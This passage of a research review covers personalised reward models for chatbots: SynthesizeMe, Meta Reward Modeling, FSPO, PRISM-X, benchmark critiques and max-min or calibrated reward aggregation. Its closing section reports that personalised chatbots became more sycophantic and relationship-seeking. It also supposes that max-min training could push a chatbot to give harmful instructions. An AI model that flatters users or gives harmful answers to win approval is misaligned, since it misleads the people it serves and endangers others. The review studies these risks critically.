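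*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) summarises a person in words. A language model guesses which of two answers the person preferred and why, and the program keeps the reasons that led to correct guesses. The program repeats this with ten random sets of comparisons and keeps the set whose reasons best predict some of the person's other choices. The model then uses those reasons to write a short description of the person, called a persona. The program runs ten more trials to choose the most useful comparisons, then puts them with the persona in a prompt for a language model that judges new answers.

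People in this setting often supply only 5 to 15 comparisons, so the program can easily select a useless set of reasons by chance. If it sets three comparisons aside for checking, a useless set gets all three right one time in eight. With ten useless sets, there is a 74% chance that at least one gets all three right.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the full prompt raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. Showing only the selected comparisons also gave 62.0%, while the persona alone gave 53.7%. In 12 of 14 tests with other models, the full prompt did better than a prompt with no personal information. The exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models on Chatbot Arena, which Ryan and colleagues suspect Google had trained on that public data.

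The researchers also checked the personas against what people had written about their own wishes. Another model judged 56% of the personas a strong match for the right person, but it also judged 46% to 47% a strong match for a randomly chosen person, so many of the personas must be vague enough to suit almost anybody.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) objects that methods such as those of Hejna and Sadigh assume people already know what they prefer in unfamiliar situations. Its system instead uses a language model to help people think through their values in conversation, then translates what they say into a reward function. This takes more of a person's time than comparing a few answers, but it can help someone who hasn't yet formed a preference.

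### Do they beat one shared reward model?

Cai and colleagues compared most of these methods on two datasets. The first, PRISM, contains conversations in which people from many countries compared chatbot answers. The researchers kept the 1,287 people with at least six conversations, who had about six each. In the second dataset, 40 people each made about 3,750 choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Half the people in each dataset were available for training, and the other half were newcomers. On Reddit, each training person supplied 100 comparisons and each newcomer 50. The table gives the average accuracy per person, in per cent, over 20 random splits.

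| Method | PRISM, everyone | PRISM, newcomers | Reddit, everyone | Reddit, newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1, no further training | 59.5 | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Skywork V2, no further training | 60.3 | 60.1 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| One shared Bradley–Terry model | 64.4 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| Group preference optimisation | 64.2 | 64.2 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.3 | 64.0 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
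| PAL | 61.5 | 61.4 | 64.5 | 65.9 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 63.1 | 68.3 | 68.6 |
| SynthesizeMe, prompt only | 63.7 | 63.4 | 66.5 | 66.3 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.4 | 64.5 | 68.1 | 68.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Skywork V1 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 68.8 | 69.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, Skywork V2 | 65.3 | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.6 |

With 150 comparisons from each person in the Reddit training set, the shared model scored 68.1% and the best version of Meta Reward Modeling scored 69.7%. The table contains at least one error, because PAL's score for everyone on Reddit (64.5%) is lower than its scores for both halves (65.8% and 65.9%).

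The methods take as input an embedding, which is an internal description of each answer from Skywork, a family of public reward models. Cai and colleagues write that most of the competing methods used the embedding from V1, so the last row, which uses the newer V2, has an advantage. The fair comparison on PRISM is therefore 64.9% against 64.4%, a gain of 0.5 points instead of 0.9. On Reddit, it is 68.8% against 67.8%. The table has no shared Bradley–Terry model built on V2, so we can't tell from it how much meta-learning adds to the newer embedding.

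To find out which parts of the method matter, the researchers removed them one at a time from the V1 version. These are the results for newcomers on PRISM:

| Version | All newcomers | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| No meta-learning | 63.1% | 36.1% |
| No extra weight on badly fitted people | 64.5% | 37.2% |
| One network instead of base functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |

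Without meta-learning, fitting personal weights to so few answers gives worse results than the shared model, which scores 64.2%. With the learned starting point, the method scores 0.7 points higher than the shared model.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning individual tastes. With only one base function, a positive weight just scales a person's rewards, so everyone gets the same ranking of answers. Yet Cai and colleagues report that adding a second base function improved accuracy only slightly, and that adding more made no noticeable difference. Accuracy did rise as newcomers supplied more comparisons, so those comparisons must have helped somewhat.

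The 37.9% accuracy for the worst-served tenth is below the 50% expected from guessing, but chance could explain it. The researchers picked these people by their test scores, and each person had only about three conversations for testing. If the model had a true accuracy of 65% for everyone, and each person had 12 independent test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would still score about 40%. The model may get some people's tastes backwards, but showing this would take a second set of answers from the same people.

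Ryan and colleagues also found a shared reward model hard to beat. On their selection of PRISM conversations, a shared model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.3%, while variational preference learning scored 58.2%, group preference optimisation 56.5% and PAL 54.2%. The shared model had the advantage of being able to train on the full dataset. Adding personas slightly lowered the 8B model's score and slightly raised the 70B model's, but both changes were within the margin of error.

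Meta-learning also depends on how the earlier people's preferences differ. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) studies when differences between users let a learner identify the parts of a shared reward representation that determine each user's best answer. If every earlier person cares about length exactly twice as much as formality, their choices reveal only that one combination, and adding more such people would not help the model serve a newcomer who cares only about formality. The 20 training people in each Reddit split might easily have left out some tastes, especially as the labellers followed a strict rubric.

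### Adapting the chatbot itself

Higher accuracy on comparisons doesn't guarantee better answers, and Cai and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their rewards. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot to read a few of a person's comparisons before it answers. Let π be the probability that the chatbot gives to an answer after reading the comparisons, and let π_ref be the probability under the original chatbot. If the person preferred answer a to answer b in a held-out comparison, one version of the loss is

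$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}-\log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.5, the loss is zero when the ratio of a's probability to b's is e (about 2.7) times what it was in the original chatbot. The loss rises as much for overshooting this target as for undershooting it, so training doesn't keep pushing the chatbot towards certainty. The chatbot can also write a description of the person and then use it when answering, much as SynthesizeMe does.

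N comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᴺ kinds of people, so four can distinguish at most 16. In practice they distinguish fewer, because some answers are predictable from others.

Singh and colleagues trained a chatbot on more than a million comparisons from simulated people and found that the data had to be varied and consistent. They had a language model list several viewpoints on a question before writing answers, which added variety. They made the choices more consistent by adding detail to any description of a simulated person that was too vague to imply a clear choice. Real people are often indifferent, though, and a chatbot trained only on people with clear preferences may infer a preference from an answer that someone picked at random.

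The personalised answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time in an automatic evaluation with simulated people, and 70% of the time in a study with real people. The study with real people is more direct evidence of a benefit than any of the accuracy figures above, because people judged the system's answers. But it compared personalised answers only with unpersonalised ones, so it doesn't show that FSPO is better than training a chatbot on a personal reward model.

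### What each newcomer requires

The methods ask for similar numbers of answers but differ in the computing and storage that each new person or task needs.

| Method | Answers in the experiments | Work to adapt | Stored for each person or task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | 36–100 from people, or 200–2,500 artificial | Repeated fitting, plus robot practice | A whole reward network |
| Meta Reward Modeling | About 3 conversations (PRISM) or 50 comparisons (Reddit) | One gradient step | 2 weights |
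| Group preference optimisation | 15–20 survey questions | None | The examples |
| SynthesizeMe | Often 5–15 comparisons | Many calls to a language model | A written prompt |
| FSPO | A few comparisons | None | The comparisons and perhaps a description |

Methods with no adaptation step still need extra compute for each new question, because the model has to read the examples again unless the system saves the intermediate results. This takes little compute for the small transformer in group preference optimisation, but much more for a large language model with long answers in its prompt. SynthesizeMe also needs a lot of compute at the start, since two rounds of ten trials could take about 200 language model calls for someone with ten comparisons. Cai and colleagues found it slow enough that they tested it on only a quarter of each person's test data.

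The shared part only needs to be trained once, which can take little compute if the method builds on an existing embedding. Chen and colleagues could run any of their PAL experiments on a single consumer graphics card, and a typical experiment finished within two hours. Meta Reward Modeling takes longer to train than an ordinary model of the same size because it adapts to every person in each batch, but it adapts only two weights at a time. FSPO fine-tunes a language model on long prompts, which takes far more memory.

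Written personas are the only stored form that people can easily read and correct. A leaked persona can expose private details, while two leaked weights reveal little without the base functions. All of these methods treat a person's answers as evidence of one fixed preference, so someone whose tastes have changed needs a way to remove old answers. FSPO can drop them from the prompt. Meta Reward Modeling has to keep the comparisons as well as the two weights, so that it can restart from the shared weights and repeat the adaptation step without the old answers.

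## Checking the fitted model and choosing what to optimise

A personalised reward model that scores well on people from its training data may still fail to adapt to anyone else, so a team should hold out whole people, or whole tasks for a robot. For each held-out person, the team also has to keep every conversation entirely within the support set or the query set. Someone who rates four answers to one prompt produces six pairs. If the support set includes a beating b and b beating c, the model can predict that a beats c in the query set without learning anything that applies to another prompt.

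The next check compares the personalised model with one shared model trained on the same data, and with itself when each person's answers are swapped for a stranger's. Suppose the personalised model scores 68% normally and 67% with swapped answers, while the shared model scores 65%. Only one point of the three-point gain over the shared model comes from using the person's own answers. The other two points probably come from a bigger or better-trained network.

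The shared model is often hard to beat. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, found that a shared model predicted 77.9% of new people's choices on PRISM, while personalised methods scored between 52.8% and 74.3%. Personalisation helped on choices between summaries of Reddit posts, where ten training people had each supplied about 2,100 answers. PAL scored 87.0% there and LoRe 82.6%, against 73.7% for the shared model. Rezk and colleagues also report that LoRe's released code did not reproduce its published gain over a shared model.

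Average accuracy can hide people whom the model serves badly, but the lowest scores may be partly bad luck. To check, a team can use half of each person's test answers to find the tenth of people with the lowest scores, then score those people on the other half. If they were only unlucky, their second score will be close to the average.

People's own inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. If people give the same answer to a repeated question with probability R, the best possible accuracy is at most

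$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2R-1}}{2}$$

If people repeat their answers 62% of the time, the ceiling on a model's accuracy is 74%, so an accuracy of 65% is much better than it looks. The true ceiling is lower if some questions are easier than others, or if people remember their first answers. Agreement between different people is the wrong ceiling for a personal model, because the person receiving the answer may be more consistent than annotators are with each other. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agree only moderately about personalised answers, and that reward models' scores correlate with human ratings at only about 0.3.

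The team should then change the situation, which means moving the objects for a robot, or testing new topics and pairs of answers of equal length for a chatbot. The last and most expensive check is whether people prefer the behaviour that the reward model produces.

### What the benchmarks measure

PRISM's 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first wrote down how they wanted an AI system to behave (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PRISM-X*). They then typed their own prompts and rated answers from up to four chatbots. The highest-rated chatbot continued the conversation and gave two more answers to rate at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings.

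PRISM is good for testing whether a model can predict the choices of real people who were not in its training data. But its participants are disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking, and its chatbots date from 2023 and were told to keep answers under 50 words. Because people wrote their own prompts, two people rarely rated the same answers, so the data provide little direct evidence of how often people disagree about the same pair of answers.

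Ryan and colleagues, who also built SynthesizeMe, made PersonalRewardBench from PRISM and Chatbot Arena. They kept people with at least five comparisons, used a language model to find prompts where personal taste could matter, and selected pairs on which five language-model judges disagreed. About half the people are in the test set. This filtering makes personalisation matter more, but judges may also disagree because two answers are equally good, in which case a person's choice is random and can't be predicted. Removing PRISM pairs with nearly equal ratings should reduce this problem.

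The similarly named *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the list and one that avoided it. Gemini 3 Flash was also the best judge, scoring 72% to 76% across three subject areas without seeing the list or the person's history, so the two answers must differ in more than personal fit. Human annotators also rated the answers that avoided the list as less helpful, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the others.

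Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP to compare a system's output with something the person wrote. It uses researchers' abstracts and titles. The preferred title is the author's own, and the rejected one comes from another author's paper on a similar subject. A shared model picks the correct title 85% of the time, probably because that title fits the abstract better, which has little to do with the author's style.

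| Benchmark | People | Data from each person | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 5 or 6 conversations | The model predicts ratings of short answers |
| PersonalRewardBench | 131 from Chatbot Arena, 723 from PRISM | Median of 7 and 22 pairs | The model predicts choices on which general judges disagree |
| Personalized RewardBench | 2,830 | One question and a history of earlier ones | The model recognises answers that meet a written list |
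| Pref-LaMP | 611 | About 49 pairs | The model recognises, or the system imitates, an author's titles |
| PRISM-X | 530 from PRISM | Four trials with four chatbots | People prefer one chatbot to another in use |

### Do accurate rewards produce better answers?

Rezk and colleagues tested reward-guided decoding, which leaves the chatbot's weights unchanged. At each step, the program takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), adds a multiple of the personal reward to each one's log-probability, and picks the token with the highest total. They first checked whether this combined score ranked a person's preferred answer above the rejected one. Kendall's τ between reward accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score was only 0.08 to 0.31 on the Reddit summaries and 0.17 to 0.29 on PRISM, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and about 0 means they are unrelated.

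The link to the generated text was weaker still. On Pref-LaMP, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot guided by reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points wrote titles with almost the same word overlap with the authors' own, about 46 on a 100-point scale. With no reward model, but with examples of the author's earlier titles in the prompt, the overlap was 48.9.

The same experiment shows why a reward model shouldn't be used to evaluate the outputs it guided. One method's guided titles scored higher than unguided ones under its own reward model in at least 99.8% of cases, but they overlapped slightly less with the real titles.

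These results give strong reason for caution about guided decoding but are weaker evidence about reward models in general. Guided decoding uses a reward model to score unfinished text, while reinforcement learning can use its scores for complete answers. Rezk and colleagues chose guided decoding because they consider that separate reinforcement learning for every person would take too much computation. Word overlap in titles is also a narrow measure of what someone wants from a chatbot.

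Ma and colleagues claim that their benchmark reliably predicts how well a reward model will work in practice. They ranked six reward models by benchmark score and by how well a small chatbot answered when guided by each. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers and 0.37 when it was used to train the chatbot by reinforcement learning. Both figures are higher than those for PersonalRewardBench, but a random ordering of six models would reach 0.37 about one time in four. The narrow error bars on each model's accuracy don't reduce this uncertainty, because the comparison still has only six models. Another limitation is that a language model graded the chatbot's answers.

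PRISM-X provides more direct evidence because real users judged the behaviour. Kirk and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B on PRISM comparisons, without a separate reward model. One version learned from everyone's pooled answers. The other also learned ten input vectors for each person, as a weighted combination of shared components. Two years after giving their original answers, 530 participants talked to both versions, the original Llama, and a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt, without knowing which was which.

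| Chatbot | Chosen after the first answer | Rating compared with original Llama (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Original Llama | 22.0% | 0 |
| Personal description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training achieved about three quarters of the gain in ratings, and the remaining 1.5 points were statistically significant but small. Both gains held for conversations about emotional wellbeing, which was not one of PRISM's categories. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the pooled version may already personalise a little, because people who ask similar questions often want similar answers. The poor result for prompting applies to small models with simple prompts. Prompting's shorter answers explain much of the penalty, since each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds of someone choosing it by 1.57.

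### Simulated users

Many of the large gains from personalisation come from experiments with simulated users. FSPO's personalised answers, for instance, did much better with simulated people than with real ones. *PRISM-X* directly tested replacing real users with simulated ones by having GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile.

The simulated users' overall preferences among the four chatbots had a correlation of at least 0.98 with real users' preferences, so this experiment doesn't show simulators exaggerating the average gain. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o picked a participant's favourite chatbot 40% of the time when it read that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own, compared with 25% for guessing. When Kirk and colleagues compared participants' own ratings with their rankings in the same trial, the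 two agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

The order of presentation also affected simulated users much more than real people. Simulated users who held their own conversations preferred the first chatbot in the list 45% of the time and the last one only 7% of the time. For real people, the figures were 24% and 29%. The simulated users were also more agreeable and chose less varied topics than real people did.

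Simulated users who are too agreeable can make a system look better than it is. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites one study in which simulated users were too cooperative and another in which the choice of simulator changed an AI agent's measured success. Simulations are still useful for finding faults with little effort, with the order randomised, but showing that a system serves individuals requires answers from those individuals.

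### Three answers and two groups

When people want different things, even a perfect set of reward functions doesn't settle what a system should do. Suppose a chatbot can give a full technical explanation, a medium-length answer or a one-line answer. Group A, 60% of users, values these at 10, 1 and 0. Group B, the other 40%, values them at 0, 1 and 10.

| Rule | What the chatbot does | Group A | Group B | Average | What it compares across people |
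|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Full explanation | 10 | 0 | 6 | Sizes of differences |
| Max-min over single answers | Medium answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | Levels of reward |
| Max-min over lotteries | Tosses a coin between the full explanation and the single line | 5 | 5 | 5 | Levels of reward |
| Sampling by group size | Picks A's favourite 60% of the time and B's 40% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | Nothing |
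| Asking first | Each group's favourite | 10 | 10 | 10 | Nothing, if the question is free and perfect |

Max-min makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. If the chatbot must always give the same answer, max-min picks the one that neither group likes. Scoring answers by a low enough quantile of reward would pick the same one. If the chatbot can randomise between answers, max-min gives both groups five times as much expected reward. Borda count, which uses only rankings, picks the full explanation here.

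The average depends on the units of each group's rewards. If B's true rewards were twice as large, the single line would win with an average of 8. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change the winner, because it raises all three averages equally. Max-min depends on both the units and the constant. If B's rewards were 10, 11 and 20, the full explanation would give both groups 10, and max-min would pick it. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of each reward function, so a team that uses max-min has to choose it. The team could, for example, measure each group's gain over the original chatbot, but it would still have to decide how much gain in one group equals a given gain in the other.

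### What a question is worth

Without knowing the group, the best available average is 6. A question that always identifies the group raises the average to 10, so the question is worth 4. All of the gain goes to group B, since group A was already getting its favourite.

If the answer identifies the group correctly with probability q, and the chatbot acts on it, the average reward becomes 10q. When q is above 0.6, the question is worth 10q − 6, which is 2.8 at q = 0.88. At 0.6 or below, the chatbot does just as well by always giving the full explanation. An imperfect question also makes group A worse off. At q = 0.88, group B's reward rises from 0 to 8.8 while group A's falls from 10 to 8.8, so a team has to compare the two groups again to decide whether to ask. It should also subtract the time and annoyance of answering from the question's value.

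In practice, we usually learn much less from a single comparison. In tests of SynthesizeMe on Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues found that each extra comparison from a person raised accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. People do seem willing to answer. On average, participants in *PRISM-X* rated the acceptability of methods that rely on explicit answers and ratings at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or psychological traits.

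### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues apply max-min to the reward functions that they fit to different groups. If π is the chatbot's probability distribution over answers and r_u is group u's reward function, the aim is

$$\max_\pi\ \min_u\ \Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

The second term keeps the chatbot close to its original version, π_ref. Because π is a distribution, training can produce the coin toss in the example rather than the medium answer.

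They first showed the problem with film reviews. The majority wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted concise text and didn't care how positive it was. A chatbot trained on a single reward function wrote very positive text and ignored conciseness. They report that max-min training outperformed existing methods in experiments with GPT-2 and the larger Tulu2-7B. The film-review task is a favourable case because a review can be both positive and short, so it doesn't show what happens when no answer suits both groups.

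Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a chatbot trained on one reward function falls short of one built for a particular group. The bound is larger for smaller groups and for groups with more distinctive preferences. They call this an impossibility result for single-reward training, but max-min doesn't remove the conflict between groups, because if two groups' ideal chatbots differ, any single chatbot must fall short for at least one of them.

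Max-min also takes a lot of resources to train. *MPO* (2025) notes that max-min requires several reward models as well as reinforcement learning, and that competing objectives can make training unstable.

### Calibrated sets of reward functions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid comparing the sizes of different people's rewards. They fit a small weighted set of reward functions so that, for each pair of answers, the weight of the functions preferring a matches the share of people who prefer a. If these shares are p̂ and p, the set is calibrated to within ε when

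$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat p(a,b)-p(a,b))^2\big]\le\varepsilon$$

with the average taken over prompts and pairs of answers. Only the order that each function gives to the answers matters.

The number of functions needed grows in proportion to 1/ε and doesn't depend on the size of the population, much like the sample size for an opinion poll. If a team could copy the reward functions of k randomly chosen people, the expected squared error for each pair would be p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Twenty-five functions would therefore keep the expected squared error to 0.01 or less, which means a typical error of at most about 10 percentage points.

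Since nobody can copy people's reward functions, Halpern and colleagues fit one function to the observed vote shares, then fit each new one to the remaining errors, readjusting all the weights each time. This method needs several judgements of the same pair, but not the identities of the people who gave them. As with other anonymous comparisons, quite different sets of functions can fit the votes equally well, so the fitted functions need not correspond to real groups.

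Halpern and colleagues fitted eight reward functions to each of four datasets, three with human judgements and one with scores from other models. Two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible single function on new prompts, and the gains tapered off at around six. This comparison is easy to win because it assumes that a single function predicts everyone will prefer the same answer. If people split 60:40, that prediction has a squared error of 0.16, whereas an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 60% and have no error. The real advantage of the set is that each function can be used to train a separate chatbot. They didn't train those chatbots, but they found that the functions ranked sampled answers differently.

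A developer could show people answers from several of the chatbots, let each person choose one, or pick one at random according to the weights. In the three-answer example, picking at random gives the 60:40 split. Letting people choose gives everyone a reward of 10, but each person has to answer one question.

### Flattery and harmful requests

A system that learns what each person likes may learn to tell them what they want to hear. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could worsen sycophancy, and Halpern and colleagues worry about echo chambers and polarisation.

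*PRISM-X* partly supports the objection. The two trained chatbots, taken together, scored 0.50 points higher than the two untrained ones for sycophancy on a 10-point scale, and 0.63 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. People gave higher ratings to chatbots that showed more of either trait. With length and the other measured traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. If these links are causal, the extra sycophancy added about 1.1 points to the trained chatbots' ratings and more specific answers added about 2.2, so sycophancy was only part of their appeal.

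The increase combines both trained chatbots, so it isn't evidence that fitting individuals causes more flattery than pooled training. Training on pooled data also rewards flattery if most people like it, as OpenAI's faulty GPT‑4o update suggests. The objection applies most strongly to optimising for immediate approval, with or without personalisation. Personalisation could still make the problem worse by finding the most susceptible people, which an average over all participants wouldn't reveal.

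Halpern and colleagues propose using a small set of reward functions to limit how closely a system can follow one person's tastes. They also prove that a team can remove functions that disagree unusually often with the population without losing too much calibration. But this guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. They define an outlier as a function that disagrees with people more than β times as often as the best function does, plus a margin, and they prove only that outliers have at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. In one of their datasets, the average majority was 63%, so even the best function would disagree with a random annotator about 37% of the time. With β = 3, no function could count as an outlier, because it would have to disagree more than 100% of the time.

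Removing outliers is also a poor defence against flattery, because a taste that most people share is not an outlier. It could instead discard a harmless minority taste, such as a strong dislike of small talk.

Harmful requests need a firmer limit. Max-min could even prioritise them, because people who want dangerous instructions get little reward from a chatbot that refuses, and so may count as the worst-off group. Subtracting a fixed penalty for harm is also unreliable, because the scale of fitted rewards is partly arbitrary. If the penalty is 5 and someone's reward for a harmful answer is 10 points higher than for a refusal, the system still gives the harmful answer. Ryan and colleagues propose checking answers against strictly enforced guidelines. If the system discards answers that fail the check before it compares personal rewards, no preference can outweigh the limit, although the check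 can still make mistakes.

Such a filter works less well for flattery, which comes in degrees and may break no rule. A team can test for flattery by writing pairs of answers that give the same advice with and without praise, then checking whether the reward model scores the answers with praise higher. The team can also ask people weeks later whether the advice helped. Kirk and colleagues measured only immediate reactions, so we can't tell from their ratings whether the chatbots people preferred were also better for them.
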